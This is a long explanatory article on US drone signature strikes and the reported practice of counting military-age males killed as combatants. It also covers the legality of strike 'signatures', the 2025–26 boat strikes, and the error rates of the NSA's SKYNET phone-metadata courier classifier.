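# US drone signature strikes, the counting of "military-age males" as combatants, and algorithmic targeting

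## The 2012 report and how the dead were counted

The United States began killing suspected militants with armed drones outside its declared war zones in 2002, and over the following years carried out hundreds of such strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the military's Joint Special Operations Command ran the strikes separately, each with its own list of targets, according to the research group MERIP (2012). Strikes became more frequent in George W. Bush's last year as president and again under Barack Obama, who took office in January 2009.

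A personality strike targeted a named, identified person, while a signature strike targeted people whose names were unknown but whose behaviour or location matched a set of signs of militancy. Both were subject to the principle of distinction, which allows a party to an armed conflict to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), a guide from Military.com, notes that the rule applies in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, and that the United States accepts it as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

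Distinction depends on a person's role or conduct, neither of which a drone camera shows very well. The camera does show a person's sex and rough age, so the military uses the phrase "military-age male" for a man or older boy whom an observer judges, often only by appearance, to be old enough to fight. The phrase gives him no legal status. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, military doctrine does not define it. In insecure parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require a biometric scan of any "fighting-age" male, meaning any male from fifteen to seventy.

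Critics of automated warfare now cite the drone campaign as a forerunner of software that proposes people for attack, such as the Israeli army's Lavender. They often conflate three things: signature strikes, a reported method of counting the dead, and SKYNET, an experiment in which the US National Security Agency scored phone users in Pakistan. The three had different purposes, and the evidence for each is different. The counting method became public in May 2012.

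### What the Times reported

On 29 May 2012 The New York Times published *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a long account of Obama's part in the strikes based on interviews with three dozen of his current and former advisers. After the first strike of his presidency killed innocent Pakistanis, Obama told the CIA that he would decide personally whether to go ahead with a strike unless the agency had "near certainty" that no civilians would die. Becker and Shane reported that the order did not change the programme much, partly because Obama had embraced a disputed way of counting civilian casualties.

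Becker and Shane reported that this method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone ...", with an exception where there is "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". Retellings usually drop both "in effect" and the exception. "In effect" describes the method's result, and Becker and Shane did not claim to have seen an instruction in those terms. Analysts would have produced the same tallies if they had simply treated the people a dead man was with as evidence against him. Under the exception, an analyst could reclassify a man as a civilian after his death, but only if explicit evidence of his innocence turned up.

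The article's sources for the counting method were "several administration officials", all unnamed, speaking about a classified programme. Elsewhere the article calls the method the CIA's, and it also uses the milder words "acceptance" and "acquiescence" for Obama's part in it. It is therefore evidence that the president went along with an agency's way of counting, but it does not establish that he devised it or that the military counted the same way in Yemen and Somalia.

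Officials defended the approach as simple logic, arguing that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were probably up to no good. One of them argued that al-Qaeda was paranoid and insular, and that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides to the border on trucks loaded with weapons. The inference about the truck is reasonable mainly because of the weapons, but the method as reported required only that a man be of fighting age and in the strike zone.

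Some officials outside the CIA were troubled enough by the counting method to complain to the White House. One called it "guilt by association" and the resulting estimates "deceptive". The official objected to the reasoning that "there were seven guys, so they must all be militants", when the people counting the corpses were not sure who the dead were.

### A rule about the dead

Becker and Shane described a rule for classifying people after an attack had killed them, not a criterion for choosing targets. Their subject was casualty figures, and the exception they reported relied on posthumous intelligence, which could not inform a decision to fire. Such a rule would count a thirty-year-old farmer killed while walking past as a combatant, but this does not show that he could have been targeted for his age and sex alone.

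Many readers immediately took the counting method as a rule for choosing targets. On 1 June, a commentary in Common Dreams (2012) described the men in a strike zone as "presumed to be combatants and therefore targetable". Gabor Rona, legal director of the advocacy group Human Rights First, told ProPublica that he had never before heard that being a certain age in a certain place "can make you targetable". The Council on Foreign Relations introduced the passage as the administration's methodology for signature strikes, though Becker and Shane had not described it that way. A more careful commentary, published in Common Dreams (2012) on 7 June, treated the breadth of the target list as one problem and the classification of people whom nobody had targeted as another, perhaps deeper one.

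The misreading has some basis, though. If planners applied the same presumption to the men they could see when estimating a strike's expected civilian deaths, they would leave unknown men out of the estimate. An attack likely to kill five such men would then pass a test of "near certainty" that no civilian would die. Becker and Shane come close to suggesting this when they write that the method "did little to box him in", but they did not report that planners used it this way, and nobody has since documented such use.

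The death count can depend heavily on how unidentified men are classified by default. Suppose a strike kills seven men, and analysts can identify two as militants but know nothing about the other five.

| Treatment of the five unknown men | Militants | Civilians | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume them militants | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Presume them civilians | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| List them as unknown | 2 | 0 | 5 |

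Presuming that the five unidentified men were militants makes the civilian share of the seven dead zero, while presuming that they were civilians makes it 71%. Listing them as unknown gives a range of zero to five civilian deaths. If an informant later shows that one of the five was a shopkeeper, the first presumption yields six militants and one civilian, while the second leaves the count unchanged. Presuming that everyone is a civilian can also mislead, because a commander's companions may well be his bodyguards.

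A presumption of militancy is hard to overturn because someone has to find the dead person's family. *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet’s mettle*, a book extract in Popular Science, describes how American troops did this in the Pech valley of northeastern Afghanistan between 2006 and 2010. Patrols from nearby outposts walked to the site of an air strike, sometimes within hours, took photographs and spoke to relatives. The CIA had no such patrols in Pakistan's border region.

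### The presumption of civilian status

The law sets the opposite default for the decision to attack. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, says that in case of doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, as Lawfare notes. The treaty also deals with international armed conflicts, so the argument over a campaign against al-Qaeda is mostly about whether customary law contains the same presumption.

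The Pentagon long held that the law of war does not presume people to be civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, a senior civilian lawyer for the Army, compares the old and new wording of the department's Law of War Manual. The December 2016 version stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Its drafters feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would reward fighters who hide among civilians. On 11 July 2023 the department's general counsel reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. Age and sex may be relevant, but the manual calls the mere fact that someone is a military-aged male "speculative and insufficient" as grounds for attack.

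Meier regards the new text as a statement of what American forces already did. The text leaves room for judgement. Another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series quotes a footnote that warns against applying courtroom rules of evidence to combat. According to Lawfare, no scholar argues that any doubt at all forbids an attack. The Pentagon appears not to have replaced the 2023 wording.

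The Pentagon has cut back the staff who helped put the wording into practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cited an unreleased Pentagon report, which said the department's civilian-protection centre had lost most of its staff, given up a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up the work. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that by October the military had still not accounted for dozens of victims from the previous year.

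Article 50 and the manual both cover decisions about attacks, not how to record casualties, and the manual gives the Pentagon's view, not the CIA's. A government could therefore presume people were civilians before firing and militants afterwards, and the tally alone would not breach Article 50. But the tally would hide breaches, because an unlawful attack on five men nobody knew anything about would be recorded as an attack on five combatants.

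### Official claims and official denials

In June 2011, a year before the Times article, Obama's counterterrorism adviser John Brennan claimed that for nearly a year "there hasn't been a single collateral death" from the strikes. A senior official told Becker and Shane that civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama were in the "single digits". Three former senior intelligence officials told them they did not believe the number was that low. In June 2012, ProPublica cited independent estimates that ranged from the high double digits for Pakistan alone to the high hundreds when countries such as Yemen and Somalia were included.

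The reported counting rule would explain part of that gap, as Becker and Shane suggest, but it cannot explain all of it. The rule covers men of fighting age, so officials should still have counted a woman or small child killed in a strike as a civilian. For Brennan's count to be zero, either strikes killed no women or small children for a year, or officials lacked or did not believe the evidence of such deaths.

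ProPublica asked the White House about the report and got no comment on the record. An anonymous administration official said it was "not wrong" that when fighting-age males are in a house where the government knows people are building explosives or plotting an attack, it assumes that all of them are involved. This is the closest thing to a confirmation that exists, but it is narrower than what the Times printed, because it covers males in such a house rather than all those in a strike zone. It also sounds like an assumption made before a strike as much as after one. The official conceded that the administration did not always know who was in a place it had marked for attack.

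The CIA did not immediately answer ProPublica's questions. Jay Carney, the White House press secretary, spoke of the "extraordinary measures" the president took to avoid civilian casualties but did not address how those casualties were counted. Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew of no change in how officials counted the dead, which could mean that the practice was old or that the committee had not heard of it.

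The first official denial came a year later, in a footnote to the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* of May 2013. The document set out conditions for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, including near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. The footnote on the term "non-combatant" states that "males of military age may be non-combatants" and that it is "not the case that all military-aged males in the vicinity of a ...".

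An analysis on the website of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, suggested that the sentence "may mark a major sea-change" from what the Times had described. The report and the denial could then both be true, because the footnote is in the present tense and does not cover 2012. They could also both be true because a presumption with an exception for men whom later intelligence clears does not deem *all* of them combatants. The footnote contradicts the popular version of the story but is compatible with what Becker and Shane wrote.

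The government repeated the footnote almost word for word in July 2016, when it released its first overall death figures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the figures in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). They cover January 2009 to the end of 2015 and leave out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

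| Source, for 2009–2015 | Strikes | Combatant deaths | Non-combatant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 473 | 2,372–2,581 | 64–116 |
| Non-governmental organisations, as ODNI reports them | – | – | more than 200 to slightly more than 900 |

ODNI attributed the difference to intelligence that outside groups cannot see and to misinformation that militants plant in the local press, while admitting "inherent limitations" in its own numbers. The official figures imply between five and six deaths per strike, so the way analysts classified people killed alongside targets could substantially affect the totals. Even a low rate of misclassification could explain the difference. If analysts had wrongly classified one in ten of the 2,372 combatants, for example, the non-combatant total would rise to between about 300 and 350, well inside the independent range, though there is no evidence for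 that particular error rate.

According to ODNI's summary, the non-combatant range includes deaths for which there was an "insufficient basis" for judging the dead person a combatant. Taken at face value, this reverses the rule the Times reported, and the five unknown men would count as non-combatants. The count then depends heavily on what analysts accepted as a sufficient basis. ODNI's examples concern a person's functions in an armed group, whether they gave or carried out orders, and acts that show real integration into the group. The examples don't include age or sex, but the list is expressly incomplete. If being found beside a known operative was enough, as officials had argued in 2012, the five men would still count as combatants. ODNI gave no breakdown by country, year or incident, so outsiders cannot check how such deaths were counted.

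### The Drone Papers

The most directly relevant leaked records come from Afghanistan, which the 2016 figures exclude. In October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a series based on classified slides about special operations. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked the documents (South China Morning Post, *Daniel Hale, leaker of America’s drone secrets, sentenced to 45 months*). He pleaded guilty, and The Intercept (2021) reported that he was sentenced to 45 months in prison.

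The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* covers Operation Haymaker, a campaign of raids and air strikes against named individuals in northeastern Afghanistan. Over five months of 2012, 27 air strikes killed 155 people whom the military recorded as "enemy killed in action". Only 19 deaths were "jackpots", meaning deaths of the intended target. The table does not show whether the 155 include the 19, but either way nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the target. It also gives the strikes a 70% success rate, which is jackpots divided by missions and does not account for the other deaths.

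Those figures show that the military applied the enemy label wholesale to people it had not set out to kill, but not that the label was wrong, since a man who dies beside a Taliban commander may be a Taliban fighter. The slides also don't contain a rule that the dead be labeled enemies by default. The evidence for that rule comes from the source who supplied the slides, who was anonymous at the time. He told The Intercept that if nothing proved that a dead man was not of military age, or was not an unlawful combatant, the military would "label them EKIA" (enemy killed in action).

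A slide about a single strike gives him some support. It records one enemy killed, though confirmation was still pending that the man was the intended target, a Taliban subcommander called Qari Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before, so it is unclear who died in the drone strike.

The Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command declined to comment on the series. The source's account matches what Becker and Shane had heard about the CIA three years earlier, including the posthumous exception. But it describes a military campaign in a declared war zone, so it makes their report more plausible without confirming that the CIA counted this way in Pakistan.

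No American agency is known to have published a written rule for classifying the men its strikes kill. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which the administration released in redacted form in August 2016 under pressure from a lawsuit, covers how strikes are approved. ODNI described its post-strike reviews only in general terms. The counting rule is known from officials' descriptions of its results, and whether anyone wrote it down remains secret.

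## Signature strikes and the people they targeted

The counting rule applied to people a strike had already killed. Before a signature strike, officials had to decide what behavior made unidentified people targets, and the government has never published the standard they used. ProPublica collected the signatures that officials had described to reporters, and found that the officials were generally anonymous and their examples often vague. Those descriptions and better-documented attacks in Afghanistan give a rough picture of how officials made these decisions.

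### From surveillance to approval

Before a signature strike, a drone could watch a compound or follow a vehicle for hours while its crew and a separate team of analysts studied the video from bases in the United States. Over days or weeks, they could build up a pattern of life, a record of a person's or place's routine, such as who visited a house and when they left. The geographer Derek Gregory writes in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (2012) that such a pattern, rather than a sudden threat, often prompted a signature strike. Software also helped analysts trace people's movements and contacts.

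Analysts then compared the pattern with signs they associated with militancy, such as a training camp or a convoy like those fleeing commanders used. This involved a good deal of inference, because video can show men loading sacks onto a truck but not what is in the sacks or what the men plan to do with it. Common Dreams (2013) reported that the CIA used other intelligence as well as drone video to check that people were militants, though one official described the test only as a "reasonable man" standard.

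Finally, someone had to approve the attack. For named suspects in Yemen and Somalia, more than a hundred officials debated the evidence by video conference, and Becker and Shane reported that approving a name could take five or six sessions. The CIA's process for Pakistan was smaller and more secretive. Obama approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia but only the more complex and risky ones in Pakistan, so the CIA could carry out many strikes there without asking him.

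Strikes on named targets also involved guesswork. On 2 September 2010, aircraft in the Afghan province of Takhar bombed a convoy that NATO said was carrying the Taliban's deputy shadow governor. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, whose investigation Gregory summarises, found that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's election agent, and nine campaign workers. Special forces had been tracking a phone that they believed belonged to the deputy shadow governor. One of Clark's sources told her, "We were not tracking the names, we were targeting the telephones." NATO insisted that it had killed the right man.

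### From Pakistan to Yemen

Signature strikes began under Bush. Until early 2008, American forces had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking in Pakistan's tribal areas. Bush's advisers then relaxed the rules, according to a New York Times report that Gregory quotes. Forces could now attack a convoy that had the characteristics of one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

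Obama disliked signature strikes when he first heard about them. The journalist Daniel Klaidman reported that the CIA's deputy director told Obama the agency could see many military-age males associated with terrorist activity, but did not necessarily know who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. He still let the strikes continue, and in Pakistan he approved signature strikes on training camps and suspicious compounds in areas that militants controlled.

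Some State Department officials complained to the White House that the CIA's criteria were too lax. One senior official told Becker and Shane about a joke that when the agency sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thinks it has found a terrorist training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading a truck with fertilizer could be bombmakers or farmers. They worried that the CIA was treating weak evidence as proof that it had found a training camp or a bomb factory. Neither complaint disputed that such places were proper targets.

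The first strike in Yemen under Obama's presidency, on 17 December 2009, killed its intended target and two neighbouring families, and unexploded cluster bombs later killed more people. When commanders asked to use signature strikes in Yemen as well, Obama initially refused, saying "We are not going to war with Yemen". His national security adviser, James Jones, put the restriction in a memo.

It lasted about two years. By then an al-Qaeda affiliate was seizing territory in Yemen, and signature strikes in Pakistan were killing many terrorist suspects, including some the CIA hadn't been sure were there. In April 2012 Obama allowed attacks in Yemen on suspects whose names the government did not know. Officials called them Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes and told Becker and Shane that the criteria were tighter than in Pakistan because they required evidence of a threat to the United States.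 The details were secret, so nobody outside the government could check how much tighter they were.

Signature strikes probably made up most of the campaign, but published figures are a poor guide to their exact share. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8% of some 500 militants killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior or mid-to-high-level figures. The other 92% did not necessarily die in signature strikes, because an attack on a named commander can also kill his low-ranking companions.

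Heller also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. This is the best evidence that the signatures worked, but the official did not say how many other people the strikes killed for each wanted man. Without that number, the claim is little help in judging how well the signatures separated militants from civilians.

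### Which signatures the law allows

An attacker may lawfully target an armed group's fighters and any civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined a fighter as someone whose continuing role in the group is to fight. Under this definition, recruiters and financiers remain civilians. American courts ruling on detention have used a broader test of whether someone takes and carries out orders within the group, which could include a person who houses or feeds its fighters.

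Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, identified at least 14 signatures in the public record. He asked whether the behaviour, if it took place, would make someone a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that it took place. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes. On the first question, he sorted the signatures as follows.

| Would the signature make someone a lawful target? | Signatures |
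|---|---|
| Yes | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; being in an al-Qaeda compound; being in an al-Qaeda training camp |
| Depends on the facts | Travelling armed towards a conflict; operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; "facilitating" terrorism; being in a rest area |
| No | Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; travelling armed in a truck in an al-Qaeda-controlled area; being in a "suspicious" compound in such an area |

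Training appears in two rows because a camp is itself a military objective, but a recruit who has left it may not yet be a fighter. To attack him elsewhere, the United States would need further evidence, such as evidence that he had trained for a specific operation. "Facilitating" is similarly vague. In a lecture on the paper, Heller said that guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting would qualify, but recruiting for the group or giving fighters food and lodging would not (UCLA International Institute, 2013).

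Better surveillance would not make "military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity" an adequate basis for a strike. Surveillance can confirm that a man is about thirty and lives in a militant stronghold, but neither fact makes him a fighter.

It is less clear that anyone used this signature to choose targets. In an earlier blog post, Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller, like many other readers, read the counting rule as a rule about choosing targets. A remark by Cameron Munter, the American ambassador to Pakistan until 2012, provides some separate evidence. Asked who could be hit, he replied, "The definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40." But Munter criticized the strikes and may have been sarcastic. Heller's legal conclusion is sound if officials did select people this way, but it does not show that they did.

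Jelena Pejic, a legal adviser at the ICRC, points out that the law of armed conflict has never required an attacker to know a target's name, and that soldiers in most wars could not meet such a requirement. This gives defenders of signature strikes a good reply to the broader charge that killing unidentified people is unlawful in itself. The attacker does need enough evidence that the person is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities, which a uniform usually provides in a conventional war. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban did not wear uniforms, so their conduct was often the only evidence available from the air, and a ban on using it would have rewarded them for hiding among civilians.

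Heller accepts this, which is why the first row of his table has entries. The reply works for behaviour that is common among fighters and rare among civilians, such as assembling bombs, but not for carrying a rifle in Yemen, where he notes that nearly all men are armed.

Some of Heller's approvals are also open to challenge. The ICRC regards transporting weapons as only indirect participation unless it is an integral part of a particular operation. Heller answers that the weapons and the truck are military objectives, so the driver's death can be lawful collateral damage. But then the attacker has to weigh that death against the military advantage. According to *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, this is hard when nobody knows who the people are, because the advantage of killing them depends on who they are.

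The second question is harder for outsiders to answer because the government kept its signatures and evidence secret. Heller doubted that the evidence was usually good enough. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group requires following him over time with intercepts and informants, and he thought the United States was unlikely to spend those resources on low-level militants or to have such sources in Pakistan's tribal areas. He gave that lecture in April 2013, before leaked documents revealed how many Pakistani phone records the NSA was collecting, so he probably underestimated the quantity of intelligence, though not necessarily its quality.

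All of this assumes that the law of armed conflict applied. Where it did not, human rights law applied, and Heller concluded that most signature strikes that are lawful in war would then violate the right to life. American judges have not settled the matter. In 2012, an alleged signature strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Their family sued. In 2017, Judge Brown, writing for an appeals court in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America*, held that the case raised a political question outside the courts' power.

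### Datta Khel and Uruzgan

On 17 March 2011, American drones fired missiles at several dozen men gathered in Datta Khel, a town in Pakistan's North Waziristan. An opinion piece in Common Dreams puts the number of dead at 42, including elders and local officials. The men had met for a jirga, a tribal council, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. In *Living Under Drones* (2012), by researchers from Stanford and New York University, survivors say the elders had told the local army post about the meeting ten days in advance.

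The video of the strike is still secret. Observers watching from the air could have seen a large group of men, some of them armed, in a district where militants were active, but could not have heard what the men were discussing. Anonymous American officials said afterwards that the men were heavily armed, that some had links to al-Qaeda and that all of them had behaved like militants. Villagers told the Associated Press that four of the dead were militants and the other 38 were civilians or tribal police.

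Both accounts put some militants at the meeting, so the main disagreement is about everyone else. Munter, ambassador at the time, later remarked that one man's combatant is another man's "chump who went to a meeting". If the four militants were the target, the attackers needed to show that killing them justified 38 other deaths. Officials did not argue this, but treated the other men as militants too because of how they acted and whom they were with. Their conduct would look much the same at any armed tribal council, and Heller says the company a person keeps cannot make them a lawful target.

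Much more evidence is available about an attack in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, because the military released a redacted version of Major General Timothy McHale's investigation. The attack was a battlefield operation in support of American troops, not a CIA signature strike, but the drone crew also had to work out who strangers were from their appearance and movements.

Before dawn, a Predator crew in Nevada began following two SUVs and a pick-up truck on a mountain road. The vehicles were several miles from a special forces unit that was going to search a village for a bomb factory. Gregory, who studied McHale's report, writes that the crew interpreted nearly everything as a threat. They called the vehicles a "convoy" and cylindrical objects "rifles". When the travellers stopped to pray, a crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban, saying "seriously, that's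 what they do". The crew also described adolescents as "military-aged males".

After about three hours, two helicopters attacked, killing at least 23 people and wounding more than a dozen. The crew realised only when the smoke cleared that the victims were civilians, including women and children. Image analysts in Florida had warned during the surveillance that children might be present, but the crew played this down. McHale blamed the attack partly on the crew's inaccurate reporting.

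Prolonged surveillance did not correct the mistake, because the crew used each new observation to support what they already believed. Almost everyone in rural Afghanistan prays, so seeing people pray should not have changed the crew's estimate at all. The Uruzgan case shows that people can watch a group for hours, with a second team checking the same video, and still badly misjudge who they are, though it cannot show how often CIA analysts made similar errors.

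### How the label came to count as evidence

The Uruzgan crew called the adolescents "military-aged males", which made an observer likely to suspect them rather than protect them. The political scientist Sarah Shoker (2020), in *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, traces how the label came to have this effect. After September 2001, American forces used the category to help find insurgents who blended in with civilians. Shoker argues that, despite the official denials, military and intelligence staff relied on biases about gender, age, religion and race when they interpreted what they saw.

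Shoker's earlier thesis attributes the practice to an elaborate bureaucracy that used assumptions about gender to tell combatants from civilians, so her argument does not require a secret order to kill men of a certain age. One of these assumptions, as the charity AOAV summarises her view, was that being close to a target counted towards a person's guilt only if the person was a military-age male. For example, if a woman and her military-age brother were in a truck with a target, only the brother would be a suspect.

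The age range also varied. AOAV applies the term to all males over 16, the biometric scans in Afghanistan covered ages 15 to 70, and Munter spoke of 20 to 40. No firm rule prevented an observer from calling a tall fourteen-year-old a military-age male.

Nearly all insurgents are males of fighting age, but so is a large part of the population, which makes the category a poor proxy for insurgents. Suppose a district has 100,000 inhabitants, of whom 25,000 are military-age males, including all 1,000 of the district's fighters. Treating every military-age male as a fighter would catch all the fighters but mislabel 24,000 of the 25,000, or 96%. An analyst could reasonably use the category to rule people out, but it is almost useless for showing that a particular man is a fighter.

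### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. AiSeek's *US strike in eastern Pacific kills five* (2026) reports two death tolls from late October 2026. The Washington Office on Latin America had counted at least 238 deaths in 68 strikes, while Al Jazeera reported 243 deaths after an attack on 27 October.

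President Trump said that the people killed in the first strike were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that his government lists as a terrorist organisation. The Intercept (2026) reported that members of Congress questioned this from the start and wondered why so many people had been on the boat. In October 2025 Pentagon officials told Representative Sara Jacobs that they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. She told The Intercept (2025) that the officials said they did not need to identify the people on board, only to show a connection to a listed group or one of its affiliates.

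The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, sounded far more certain that December. The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) quotes her as saying that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". She may have meant that the Pentagon knew which group they worked for, which it could know without knowing their names.

Officials reject the term "signature strike" for these attacks. Torre.news' *Trump’s ‘drug boat’ attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic* summarises a New York Times report in which Jacobs said the officials' reason was that the strikes were "not just about pattern of life". This distinction is weak because the CIA also combined drone video with other intelligence in Pakistan. Officials also said they were aiming at the drugs, not at individuals. If so, the crews' deaths would be collateral damage, as with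 Heller's weapons truck.

That is hard to reconcile with the events of 2 September. Two men survived the first missile, and about 45 minutes later Admiral Frank Bradley ordered another, which killed them. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking told The Intercept that the admiral had not regarded the men's waving as a surrender. Whether they had surrendered would hardly matter unless Bradley considered the men themselves to be targets.

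In the boat strikes, as in signature strikes, the military attacks people without knowing their names, because intelligence about their activity links them to a hostile group. The signatures in Pakistan were supposed to indicate fighting or preparing to fight, whereas the boats' crews are suspected of smuggling drugs, which is normally a matter for the police.

Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer in Obama's first term, has called the boat strikes "extrajudicial killing on the high seas" and categorically different from Obama's drone strikes. Dorsey (2025), in *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors*, challenges such a sharp distinction. Johnson's distinction is sound on legal authority, since Congress authorised force against al-Qaeda in 2001 and has passed nothing similar for drug cartels, but it is much weaker on the practice of killing people without knowing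 who they are.

The Trump administration relies instead on a Justice Department memo that told Congress the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels (Michigan Public, 2025). The lawyers writing in Just Security deny that there is such a conflict, and question whether the crews or their cargo would be lawful targets even if there were. Wilson's assurances about intelligence address only the second of Heller's questions, whether the evidence is good enough. Unless there is an armed conflict and smuggling counts as taking part in it, even conclusive proof that a man was carrying cocaine would not make him a lawful military target.

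## SKYNET and the scoring of phone users in Pakistan

In a signature strike, people watched strangers and judged whether they were behaving like militants. With SKYNET, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, used software to search phone records for suspicious behaviour. Almost everything outsiders know about SKYNET comes from two sets of slides that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published on 8 May 2015.

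### The search for couriers

The first set, the NSA's *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, is dated 5 June 2012. It describes an experiment in finding the couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders. American intelligence valued couriers because they could lead it to those leaders. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one, partly through calling patterns, according to The Intercept.

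The NSA already knew a handful of selectors (phone and SIM identifiers) that belonged to couriers, and the team wanted to find other users who "behave similarly". It used only metadata, which records a phone's calls, contacts and location but not what anyone said. It scanned all of the roughly 55 million selectors that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The team deliberately avoided the common method of following calls outward from a known suspect, so in principle it could find a courier who had never phoned anyone the NSA was watching.

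The software described each selector with 80 features, which measured how its user travelled and used the phone. One feature was the number of different phone-mast cells a phone had connected to, which was higher for couriers than for typical Pakistani users. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day.

The second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), covers the wider programme, which used call records from major Pakistani phone companies. It lists more signs of interest, such as trips between Peshawar and Lahore, overnight stays, visits to airports, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, and a phone that received calls but never made any. Neither set lists a user's age or sex as a feature, though the slides name only some of the 80 features. Nothing in them suggests that SKYNET automated the "military-age male" label.

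The team first tried averaging the known couriers' features into a single profile and scoring everyone else by how closely they matched it. To catch half of the couriers, this method also had to flag at least 20% of ordinary users.

The team then switched to a random forest, a standard machine-learning method built from decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone connected to more than thirty cells in a week, to classify someone as "courier" or "not a courier". The software chooses useful questions based on examples that are already labeled. A single tree tends to fit accidental quirks of its examples, so a random forest builds many trees, each from a different random part of the data, and combines their results into a score.

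### The test and its error rates

The team had only seven known courier selectors, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. To represent ordinary Pakistani users, it used a sample of 100,000 random selectors and assumed that none was a target. It held out one courier at a time, trained the forest to tell the other six from the ordinary users, and checked whether the held-out courier scored higher than those users.

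The forest gives each phone user a score, and someone has to choose how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold identifies more couriers but flags more innocent people. At the threshold where the forest missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random selectors.

To get more examples, the team searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%, but the model still missed half of the couriers.

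Couriers were extremely rare among the 55 million selectors, so both rates are less reassuring than their small size suggests. The table shows the results of applying the rates to all 55 million, assuming that 100 belonged to real couriers.

| Training examples | False alarm rate | False alarms | Couriers found | Couriers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
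| Known couriers and selectors from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 | 1.1% |

Even the better version would flag 88 other selectors for every courier. This assumes there are 100 couriers, but even with 1,000, about nine in ten of the flagged selectors would still belong to someone else. The number of people affected would be somewhat lower than the number of selectors, because some people use several phones or SIM cards.

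The measured rates are also uncertain because they depend on very few cases. In a sample of 100,000, a false alarm rate of 0.008% is just eight selectors. With only seven couriers, the threshold for catching half of them depends on the score of the courier ranked third or fourth. If that person had travelled a little less, the false alarm rate could have been several times higher. The miss rate is just as uncertain. If the forest found four of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such couriers it would find runs from about 18% to 90%.

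Press accounts, including Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, refer to seven known terrorists, but the slides refer to seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards. If one courier had used two of these pairs, holding out one for testing would have left his journeys in the training data and made the test too easy.

### A ranked list

The NSA would have got the 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms if it had listed everyone above the threshold. The slides instead describe a ranking, in which the team looked at the 100 and 500 highest scores. Analysts can start at the top of such a list and stop when they run out of time, so they need never review most of the false alarms.

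To check the ranking, the NSA team counted how many of the top selectors were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. With the additional training examples, it found 6 in the top 100, compared with 0.13 expected by chance, and 21 in the top 500, compared with 0.64. The team took this as a sign that it was "on the right track".

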